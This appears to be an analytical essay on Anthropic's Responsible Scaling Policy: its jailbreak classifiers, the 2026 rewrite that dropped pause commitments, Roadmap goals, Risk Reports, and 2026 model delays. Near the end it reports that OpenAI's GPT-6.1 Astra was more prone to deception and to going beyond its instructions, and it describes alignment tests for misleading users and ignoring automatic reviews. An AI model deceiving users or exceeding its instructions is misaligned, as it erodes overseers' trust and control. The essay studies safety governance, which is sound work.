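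In his account, the RSP helped because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly adopted the goal. If the classifier kept blocking a drug company's chemists, for example, a sales manager might want a looser setting and a safety researcher might object. Without a policy, the two would have to agree on how likely a biological attack is, which neither of them knows. With the RSP, they could ask whether the looser setting would still meet the ASL-3 standard, and take the question to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer kept track of decisions that could weaken the safeguards and met regularly with staff from many departments. Karnofsky advised the officer and helped answer teams' questions about what the standard required.

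Nick Joseph, an Anthropic co-founder who ran the main stage of model training, described another advantage in a May 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. People who doubt that AI models will ever be dangerous can still accept a rule that applies only if tests show a danger, so the company can start preparing before it has persuaded them.

Publishing its reasoning also put pressure on Anthropic. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to release key material on how it evaluates and deploys its models, and in May 2025 it published the safeguards report defending its classifiers. Karnofsky, who worked on that report, said that writing it showed staff where the protection was weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed exempting a customer or changing the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the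 change in its next update. This discouraged people from weakening the safeguards, though it didn't rule out any particular change.

That is plausible, but Karnofsky didn't name a change that it prevented. It also works only for changes that someone proposes openly. Apparently nobody responsible for the standard knew about the contractor gap, so nobody had to defend it.

### Did the pressure come from the threat to launches?

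Joseph and Karnofsky emphasised different sources of pressure. Joseph stressed that a failure on safety would block a launch and its revenue, which put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. He said someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when Anthropic would have an ASL-3 model, because the team's deadline was a level of capability rather than a date. He also liked that the RSP's standard was whether the company had succeeded, not how much it had spent or how hard it had tried.

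Karnofsky thought most of the RSP's force came from having a public goal that the company's leaders supported. Anyone who put the goal at risk would meet resistance and might have to answer to senior staff. He didn't think the policy had ever made people sacrifice every other aim to meet it.

The difference matters because the 2026 rewrite kept the public goals but dropped the commitment to pause. If Joseph's explanation is the better one, the new policy is much weaker than the old one. Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he has a reason to prefer his own explanation. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its new non-binding goals less than six weeks after setting them. But those goals were to launch some research projects and finish an internal report on data retention, and both tasks are much easier than protecting every product against jailbreaks. Both men may be partly right,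 because staff may have taken the public goal seriously in the belief that missing it could stop a launch.

### Evidence from before the result

Joseph's interview is useful mainly because he gave it a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so he could not have been inventing an explanation for a success. He had reason to praise his company's policy, but he was describing pressure he saw at work.

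Other evidence from the period fits his account. By May 2024, Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 already included more research on classifiers. The October 2024 outline and the classifier research by Sharma and colleagues followed, before the release of Claude Opus 4. The researchers concentrated on the danger described in the ASL-3 threshold, which was that non-experts could get reliable and detailed help with weapons. Anthropic adopted the rule before it made the plans, did the research and released the model, as one would expect if the rule led to the work.

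The evidence on security staffing is less clear. Karnofsky recalled in a July 2025 interview (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that immediately after Anthropic adopted the RSP, the security team said it could not meet the requirements without more people, and it got them. In May 2024, Joseph put the share of staff working on security at 8%, and Anthropic expected it to grow, but it was 5.2% when the standard took effect a year later.

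The number of security staff may still have risen. If both figures count the same kinds of job, it rose as long as the company's headcount grew by more than 54% that year (8 / 5.2 = 1.54). But the share fell, and one would expect it to have risen if the approaching requirement had been drawing a growing part of the company into security.

### Other possible causes

Customer demand is a poor explanation for the first classifiers, which made Claude more expensive to run and blocked some harmless requests. Some businesses may prefer a supplier that takes safety seriously, but few of them benefit directly from a filter for biological weapons content, and it makes biologists worse off.

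Commercial pressure better explains than the RSP does why Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system to reduce cost and refusals. But a company with no requirement to meet could have solved both problems more cheaply by switching the classifiers off. Anthropic may therefore have kept the classifiers because of the RSP and worked so hard to make them cheap because of its customers.

Reputation is harder to separate from the RSP, because the policy works partly by putting the company's reputation at risk. Karnofsky said in the July 2025 interview that a company with such a policy would "at least be embarrassed" if it fell short. A published standard gives critics a specific promise to check. Without one, a company worried about its image would probably put more effort into preventing the harms that users and journalists see often, since most people never notice a biological weapons filter.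 But a single attack with Claude's help would be disastrous for Anthropic, so it had a reason to want safeguards even without a policy.

Expected laws were probably a minor cause, because they came too late to require the first classifiers. A company might want a framework because it expects such laws, but that doesn't explain why it built this particular safeguard.

It is much harder to rule out that Anthropic's researchers would have done the work anyway. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of the company's best employees had joined because they wanted to accept some commercial cost for safety. He also thought a leading AI company could reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt, and the later classifiers fit that description well. People with these aims might well have studied jailbreaks without an RSP. OpenAI built similar safeguards, but it had a framework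 too, so its example doesn't show whether a company would have done this work without one.

But researchers could not have made the rest of the company use their work. Without a requirement, the most likely result would have been a good paper and perhaps a classifier on some products, loosened once customers complained. The RSP therefore probably did more to get Anthropic to run the classifiers widely than to get someone there to invent them.

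### Did harms covered by the standard get better protection?

If the RSP made a large difference, we would expect Anthropic to have protected Claude better against the harms covered by the ASL-3 deployment standard than against other harms. The record only partly fits this prediction.

| Harm | Covered by the standard in May 2025? | When Anthropic built classifiers to detect or block it |
|---|---|---|
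| Biological weapons | Yes | In time for the May 2025 launch |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Later, with blocking of high-priority content by June 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Later, with government help |
| Cyberattacks | No | By 2026, for its Fable models |

The claim that the requirement caused the work fits biological weapons well, but chemical and nuclear weapons less well, because the requirement alone was not enough to get those classifiers built on time.

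The classifiers against cyberattacks are the best evidence against the claim that the requirement caused the work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that the October 2024 policy said only that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation". Yet by 2026 Anthropic was running cyberattack classifiers strict enough to lower a model's score on ordinary computer tasks. It accepted that commercial disadvantage for a safeguard the ASL-3 standard had not required. Anthropic's choice of what to block matched its view of where its models were becoming dangerous more closely than the standard's list of harms.

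The RSP may still have indirectly helped protect against cyberattacks. By 2026, Anthropic's work on ASL-3 had already given it a method for training classifiers, systems to run them and experience with exemptions. Karnofsky thought this experience would be useful against other kinds of misuse.

Anthropic also had better evidence of danger when it added the cyber classifiers. By then its models were so good at hacking that it offered the least restricted versions only by invitation. With biological weapons, it acted while still unsure whether Claude could give dangerous help, because the RSP required safeguards in cases of doubt. The policy's main effect may therefore have been to make Anthropic act earlier.

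Child abuse is another comparison, because it was outside the ASL-3 standard but Anthropic had strong legal and reputational reasons to prevent it. Even so, the company's other tools missed many violations by one business customer that Claude's self-assessments later found. This suggests that legal and reputational pressure doesn't guarantee good protection. But people try to misuse AI for child abuse far more often than for making biological weapons, so more cases will get through even if the safeguards are equally good.

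### The witnesses and the missing records

The main witnesses all worked for Anthropic, and some helped run the policy. Joseph co-founded the company, and Sharma and colleagues described their own invention. Karnofsky is partly judging his own work, and he is married to Anthropic's president, another co-founder. 80,000 Hours points out that the marriage gives him a large financial stake in the company and prevents people from seeing him as independent.

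Anthropic and Karnofsky had another reason to call the classifiers a success for the RSP. They were introducing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which relies on the same idea that public goals get safety work done. In July 2025 Karnofsky saw "some sign" that these policies could force companies to improve their safeguards. By February 2026 he was making the stronger claim that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without one. He may have seen more evidence by then, but he was also defending the rewrite. However, he also criticised the RSP's effect on security, which makes his praise for its effect on the classifiers easier to believe.

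Anthropic's internal records would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. Dated budgets and staff numbers could show whether work on jailbreaks grew after the company adopted the RSP in September 2023, or as its models approached the threshold. The same figures for other safety research would show whether the company was just spending more on everything. Project proposals might show whether teams cited ASL-3 when they asked for engineers.

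Knowing how Anthropic resolved conflicts between safety and business would be even more useful. The Responsible Scaling Officer's records might include requests to loosen the classifiers, with the reasons for accepting or refusing them. If a product team wanted a change and was refused because of the standard, that would be strong evidence that the requirement mattered. Former sales and product staff could also describe these conflicts, and they have less reason to make the policy look good. Anthropic could show the officer's records to an outside reviewer without publishing confidential details about customers.

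### Was it worth the effort?

Karnofsky is much more confident that the RSP led to the work on the classifiers than that the work deserved so much effort. Anthropic made Claude very hard to jailbreak on a few topics, and he wondered whether it would have been better to make it moderately hard on many. He also conceded that the researchers might have found something more valuable to do, though he liked that the project was fairly quick and produced something useful. He doesn't count an amateur with a chemical or biological weapon among the very worst dangers from AI.

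The running costs are easier to justify now than they were at first. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", and the redesigned classifiers need much less computation. In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky compared this kind of safety work to solar power, which needed a lot of research before it could compete with coal. Staff also have to handle false positives, review exemptions and update the classifiers, and Anthropic has not published what that work costs.

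The benefit is harder to estimate:

expected benefit per year = chance of a catastrophe without the classifiers × share of that risk they remove × cost of the catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, not counting the deaths, and the classifiers halve the risk. They are then worth $10 million a year if the yearly chance of a catastrophe without them is 1 in 10,000, but only $100,000 a year if it is 1 in a million. These figures are invented, but Anthropic cannot yet tell from its tests which probability is closer to the truth.

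## What happened to the requirements above ASL-3?

Anthropic withdrew the requirements above ASL-3 before it judged that any model had triggered them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the commitment to stop developing and releasing models if stronger safeguards weren't ready. In November the company told investors it had met a threshold close to one that would have required ASL-4 security under the old policy.

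### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release any model that could do catastrophic damage unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That sentence states the promise to pause fairly directly, though Karnofsky has described the promise as only implied. An exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 removed the sentence, along with ASL-4, which Anthropic had never defined.

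The policy now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic will argue for the second list but won't promise to follow it alone.

| Danger | Required before 2026 | Anthropic's own plan now | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
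| Helping expert teams make new ones | ASL-4, undefined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to beat, with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Greatly speeding up AI research | ASL-4 security, undefined | Security research, closer internal monitoring and externally reviewed risk assessments | Security near RAND's level 4, and controls that even the chief executive can't get round |

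The second row shows most clearly what Anthropic gave up. A model that could help an expert team design a new pathogen might get protections that cover more kinds of request but are no stronger than those built to stop novices.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, as Williams and Freund point out, but it changed the requirement behind them. The old deployment standard required robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic now promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they already are. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals it publishes alongside the policy, Anthropic (2026) does "hope and expect" that this will maintain the robustness the old standard required, but declines to assure any level of effectiveness against future attackers. As attackers improve, classifiers as good as those of 2025 could still satisfy the new promise but no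 longer meet the old standard.

Anthropic still commits to delaying models in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the danger is contained. Neither situation is the one Anthropic seems to think most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others didn't match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

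### Why Anthropic gave up on acting alone

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

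Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. In biology, the evidence never became clear. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. It is hard for a company to argue that others should stop if it can't show that its own model is dangerous. Anthropic added that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

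Ambiguity had not been a problem for ASL-3. The old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise, and this rule led it to activate the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Acting on doubt was easy then because the safeguards were ready. At the next level, where no safeguards were finished, the same rule could have forced the company to stop on doubt alone.

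To show how hard the higher levels would be to meet, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that its level 5, security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's less demanding level 4, so the quotation is a better argument against ASL-5 than against ASL-4. Karnofsky argued against ASL-4 more directly. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

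Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Instead, it said openly that it could not promise to meet the requirement on its own. This partly answers the critics, who had predicted that companies would rewrite hard requirements to match what they could do and then claim compliance. Admitting the problem is more honest than adopting an ASL-4 that is easy to meet, though it leaves the public no better protected.

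Anthropic could also have kept the old text and used the exception about competitors when needed. Williams and Freund thought this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little danger even when they added a lot, so they preferred an open change. Karnofsky worried that using the exception would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments when they became inconvenient. Other companies may learn the same lesson from the rewrite. Williams and Freund feared that they would use it as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

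### The case for achievable targets

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. He thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force the company to slow down or stop, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were on track, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

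Preparation for ASL-4 also lacked the urgency he had seen with ASL-3. The goals were so daunting and abstract that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing the world record.

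He bases this on three goals. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious but achievable, and the company achieved it. ASL-3 security was either too easy or unrealistic, depending on the interpretation, and had mixed results. ASL-4 was out of reach and produced little. The pattern is plausible, but three goals at one company, judged by someone who wanted to change the policy, are weak evidence for a general rule.

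Karnofsky also learned which goals were achievable only after people had worked on them. When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could jailbreak its models. A committee choosing achievable targets in 2023 might well have left out strong resistance to jailbreaks, which became the policy's main success. Part of the trouble with ASL-4 was that Anthropic had never defined it, despite promising to in 2023, so engineers had no standard to work towards.

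The deeper disagreement is about what a safety requirement is for. Karnofsky wants the largest reduction in risk for each unit of harm to the business, and a target that nobody can reach doesn't help with that. The original if-then idea was that some models might be too dangerous to build until the right safeguards existed, however long that took. An achievable target can't serve that purpose, because it is based on what the company can do rather than on what would make the model safe. The industry recommendations still describe what safety would take, so readers can at least see the gap between that and the company's targets.

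### Was this the lowering that critics had predicted?

Mowshowitz wrote that even if Anthropic kept every promise in the new policy, it would have "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". The policy calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides which arguments are strong. He sympathised with the difficulty of naming every red line in advance but thought it was a bad sign that the company could not name any. In his view, the promises that mattered most were the regular risk assessments, the Roadmap and the points at which the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could block a major advance in capabilities.

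Karnofsky conceded much of this. He didn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company pause or slow down significantly, and said a voluntary pause had never been one of his main aims. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would pause, which is one reason they minded the change less than others did. But if nobody expected Anthropic to keep the promise, the critics were right to doubt it from the start.

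The timing is less suspicious for ASL-4 than for some of Anthropic's earlier amendments. The company made the change months before it said that any threshold had been met, and Karnofsky wanted it done early because a last-minute change would look worse. The timing was closer for a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which the old policy defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

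Anthropic dropped the requirement to show that the risk was acceptable, and now has to say how large the risk is and whether the benefits justify it. It wasn't avoiding the analysis, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Comparing the levels suggests that ASL-3 survived partly because it was practical for Anthropic to meet. The company implemented ASL-3 at what it called reasonable cost, after narrowing the security standard to exclude threats from insiders with access. It withdrew ASL-4, which it saw no way to meet without a long pause. This is what one would expect if a requirement lasts only as long as the company can comply without losing its competitive position.

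But the classifiers were expensive to run at first and became cheap only after Anthropic redesigned them. If Anthropic had required only what it could afford in 2024, it might have dropped the requirement before anyone found the cheaper design. So a requirement can lead to cheaper ways of meeting it when engineers know roughly what to build and can improve it in stages. Nobody knows whether this would have happened with protection against states, because Anthropic withdrew that requirement before trying to meet it in full. Anthropic's cyber classifiers show that it will accept a visible loss of performance for safety, but pausing would be a much larger sacrifice.

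### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, in April, made it explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Trust the power to ask for a review and to approve outside reviewers.

In May, version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Roadmap still describes what seems to be the earlier threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The policy now lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But it also requires that the model be able to replace the rare expertise of a few hundred leading specialists through the whole process, from design to release, which makes the threshold harder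 to reach. Whether it is easier or harder to reach overall depends on how models improve.

The threshold for AI research gave Anthropic the most trouble. In version 3.0, AI had to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress. The difference is large because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress triples the computing power used for training and triples the efficiency of the algorithms:

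normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Version 3.4, in July, added the further condition that the overall pace of progress must rise. If AI only made up for a decline in other sources of progress, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even if progress were twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company reasoned that this situation could continue for a long time without leading to runaway progress. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic adopted it when its own research was speeding up.

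### The Roadmap's record

The Roadmap was meant to replace the pressure that the threat of a pause had created. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public but not binding, and it grades its own progress toward them. It promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't achieve them, and it keeps an archive of old goals in their original wording so that outsiders can check for changes.

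| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List and cost what an extremely secure workplace would need | 15 May, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without physical security |
| Build a prototype that shows which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Built |
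| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
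| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, and widened |

This is a fairly good record for eight months, but several of the completed goals were only to write or begin something. The automated search for jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic had called it a research problem and was only moderately confident of succeeding. Unlike the ASL-3 requirements, none of these goals delays a model's release until a safeguard works.

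The security projects show why flexible dates can be useful. In May, Anthropic postponed its study of an extremely secure workplace to work on ordinary security improvements, which Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out. It doubted then that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also begun signing all the text its models produce internally, to detect whether anyone has tampered with or replaced a model. The signing system has caught one fault, which was harmless.

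Anthropic fell short most clearly on its goal for Claude's Constitution, its public account of how the model should behave. It had planned to check samples of its training data against the Constitution, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and challenge those tests with models it had trained to misbehave. It did much of this but tested its methods less extensively than intended. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. The checks may have been unnecessary, or too weak to find anything, and Anthropic did not explain how it had ruled out the second possibility.

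In July, Anthropic had also loosened a deadline in the same goal. The goal had required it to publish a revised Constitution within 90 days of an internal update, and the change gave it 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would work best. Anthropic disclosed all of this, as it had promised, but no consequence followed, even though the episode is close to what the company said it would try to avoid.

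### What Risk Reports added

Anthropic developed Risk Reports from the document it published in May 2025 to defend its ASL-3 safeguards. It must now produce one every three to six months, describing the dangers from its released models and from some it uses only internally, its safeguards, its estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for continuing. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

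This keeps some of the old exception's honesty but doesn't require a pause. Williams and Freund doubt that it will have the same effect, because a company that reports an unacceptable risk and then defends releasing the model would cause less alarm than one that halts work. They still welcome the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them.

Anthropic published the first two reports on schedule, in February and August. The August *Risk Report* has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. Version 3.4 of the RSP narrowed one internal check on these reports. Anthropic had promised to show the complete text to all staff with ordinary clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much, but now it only has to show the text to at least 200 employees. The company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive,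 but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

An outside review of Anthropic's August report showed why omissions matter. The public version put the acceleration of Anthropic's progress at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted section and thought the public version understated the speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the baseline in Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. "Less than two" is consistent with 1.97, but it could also describe a factor of 1.3. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

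### The threshold met in November

In a filing of 10 November 2026 for its public share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI research. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

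Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. This almost certainly refers to the same threshold. The word "activated" is misleading because there was no ASL-4 to activate, whereas in May 2025 the company had activated a finished set of safeguards. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

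In the Roadmap, Anthropic estimated that AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. When AI reached it sooner, Anthropic had finished the security prototypes, the automated search for jailbreaks and the policy proposals. It had not finished automated attack investigations or the monitoring of its own AI development, and it had retired the goal on Claude's Constitution. The unfinished monitoring matters most, because Anthropic warned investors that people might lose track of how its AI-driven research works.

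Under the old policy, crossing the nearest threshold would have required security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic might have argued that no existing model had crossed it, since the old wording concerned what a model could do. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to meet the standard, pause, or use the exception about competitors. It no longer faced that choice after it removed the requirement in the February rewrite. This is the best evidence for the critics, because the requirement could have applied within nine months.

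The announcement also fits Karnofsky's argument that companies assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't force them to stop. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on forecasts, without waiting for proof. But it had another reason to be candid, since a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

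It is unclear which of the policy's remaining requirements now apply. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. The commitments to delay in certain competitive situations use the same term. Anthropic has said that the company as a whole met the threshold but that its newest model did not, and the policy doesn't explain how to treat that combination. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allowed this pause but, on the public evidence, did not require it.

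## Have models been held back until safeguards were ready?

Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2026 because the models or their safeguards fell short of what the companies wanted. Few of these decisions clearly follow from a written requirement. In most cases, the company judged its model against a standard it had not published.

### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic had done to slow down, including three separate delays that some news coverage conflated. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training, as Lotz (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead treats it as a delay to a model's release.

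| What Anthropic delayed | What it was waiting for | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | No date given |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of the next generation of models | Better protection for the weights and better alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

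Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The January review also concerns pretraining. Anthropic will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

Amodei's reason for the release pause was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The standard was therefore Anthropic's own. In the passage CyberScoop reproduces, he doesn't cite a clause of the RSP or say which kind of misuse the classifiers handled too poorly.

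The RSP doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic could release a stronger model with unchanged classifiers and still keep its own promise in the RSP. The policy recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic hasn't promised to adopt them on its own. If it is now holding its classifiers to that recommendation, it is doing more than it promised. If it is mainly worried about cyberattacks, it is acting on a danger for which the RSP has no threshold.

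There is a good reason why classifiers that were adequate for one model might not be adequate for the next:

expected harm = number of successful misuses × average harm from each

If a new model doubles the harm an attacker can do with each successful jailbreak, the classifiers have to halve the number of successes to keep the risk the same. By October, Anthropic's tests with its automated attacker, Anvil, had shown that attackers also improve as models do. Those results may have contributed to the pause.

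The limit on internal use addresses a different danger, because Anthropic's own staff are unlikely to ask Claude for help making a weapon. Amodei mentioned monitoring and controls, which guard against a model misbehaving while it works. Anthropic had not yet met its Roadmap goal of monitoring all its critical AI development, so it was sensible to slow the use of a new model until the monitoring improved. But that goal is non-binding, so this too was a decision Anthropic made at the time rather than a requirement it had to follow.

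### What Anthropic is building

Anthropic has given more detail about its work during the pretraining delay than about the new classifiers. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the company is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. It is also cleaning up its pretraining data and the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning, since flaws in either can train a model to behave badly.

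*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the company's technical employees are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. It also reports that dozens of others had moved in the preceding months, and that the company had by then repaired over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Karnofsky feared that the old security standard had crowded out this routine repair work. The number of repairs suggests he was right that there was a lot of it to do, though it doesn't show how many of the problems were serious.

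Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had restricted its strongest models more selectively, limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview. In a June timeline, The Next Web described this as withholding the company's most powerful model from the public, then wrote that Anthropic "released that model anyway". If this refers to Claude Fable 5, "anyway" is a little unfair, because Anthropic had added safeguards.

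Fable 5 and the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 share their weights and differ mainly in their classifiers, which is good circumstantial evidence that access to a model depended on its safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the Preview, an earlier model, although concern about hacking would also explain the restriction on its use.

The restriction doesn't seem to have come from a written requirement. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, so skill at hacking didn't trigger any of them. Anthropic decided at the time that these models were too dangerous for general use. Restricting access protects the public only if the restriction works, and it failed when contractors got hold of a key to the Preview.

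Fable 5's biological safeguards, unlike its cyber safeguard, have a written requirement behind them, because the RSP calls for protection against biological misuse.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about either subject, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. This lets Anthropic release the new model while withholding its extra ability on dangerous topics. It also makes false positives less costly. Suppose the new model completes 90% of programming tasks, the older one completes 70%, and a classifier wrongly flags one task in 20:

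with refusals: 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%

with the older model as a fallback: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%

These figures are invented, but they show why a company might tolerate a stricter classifier if a flag leads to a weaker answer rather than none. But users may not realise that a flag caused the weaker answer, and some thought Fable 5 itself had become less intelligent. The later Fable 5.1's lower score on harmless computer tasks also suggests that protection against hackers led to worse results for people doing ordinary technical work.

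The fallback works only on requests that the classifier flags, and the strongest model answers everything else. As models improve, each request the classifier misses becomes more dangerous, which is probably why Anthropic did not simply use the same arrangement for its next models in November.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's main case concerned the model's own behaviour. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly in alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its instructions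 to finish a task.

The system card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, gives an idea of what such tests involve. OpenAI checked whether that model respected warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and whether it misled users about its code or about a search tool that had stopped working. It also simulated how the model would behave on the company's own programming work. Such tests have no obvious pass mark. Every model fails some of them, so someone has to decide how much deception is acceptable.

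OpenAI had a written requirement to guard against unauthorised actions by any model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. GPT-6.1 was almost certainly at that level, since the models before and after it both were. But Jain's explanation, as Jackson reports it, is based on test results rather than a finding that the safeguards violated the framework. Deciding that this model fell short of the general requirement was a judgement.

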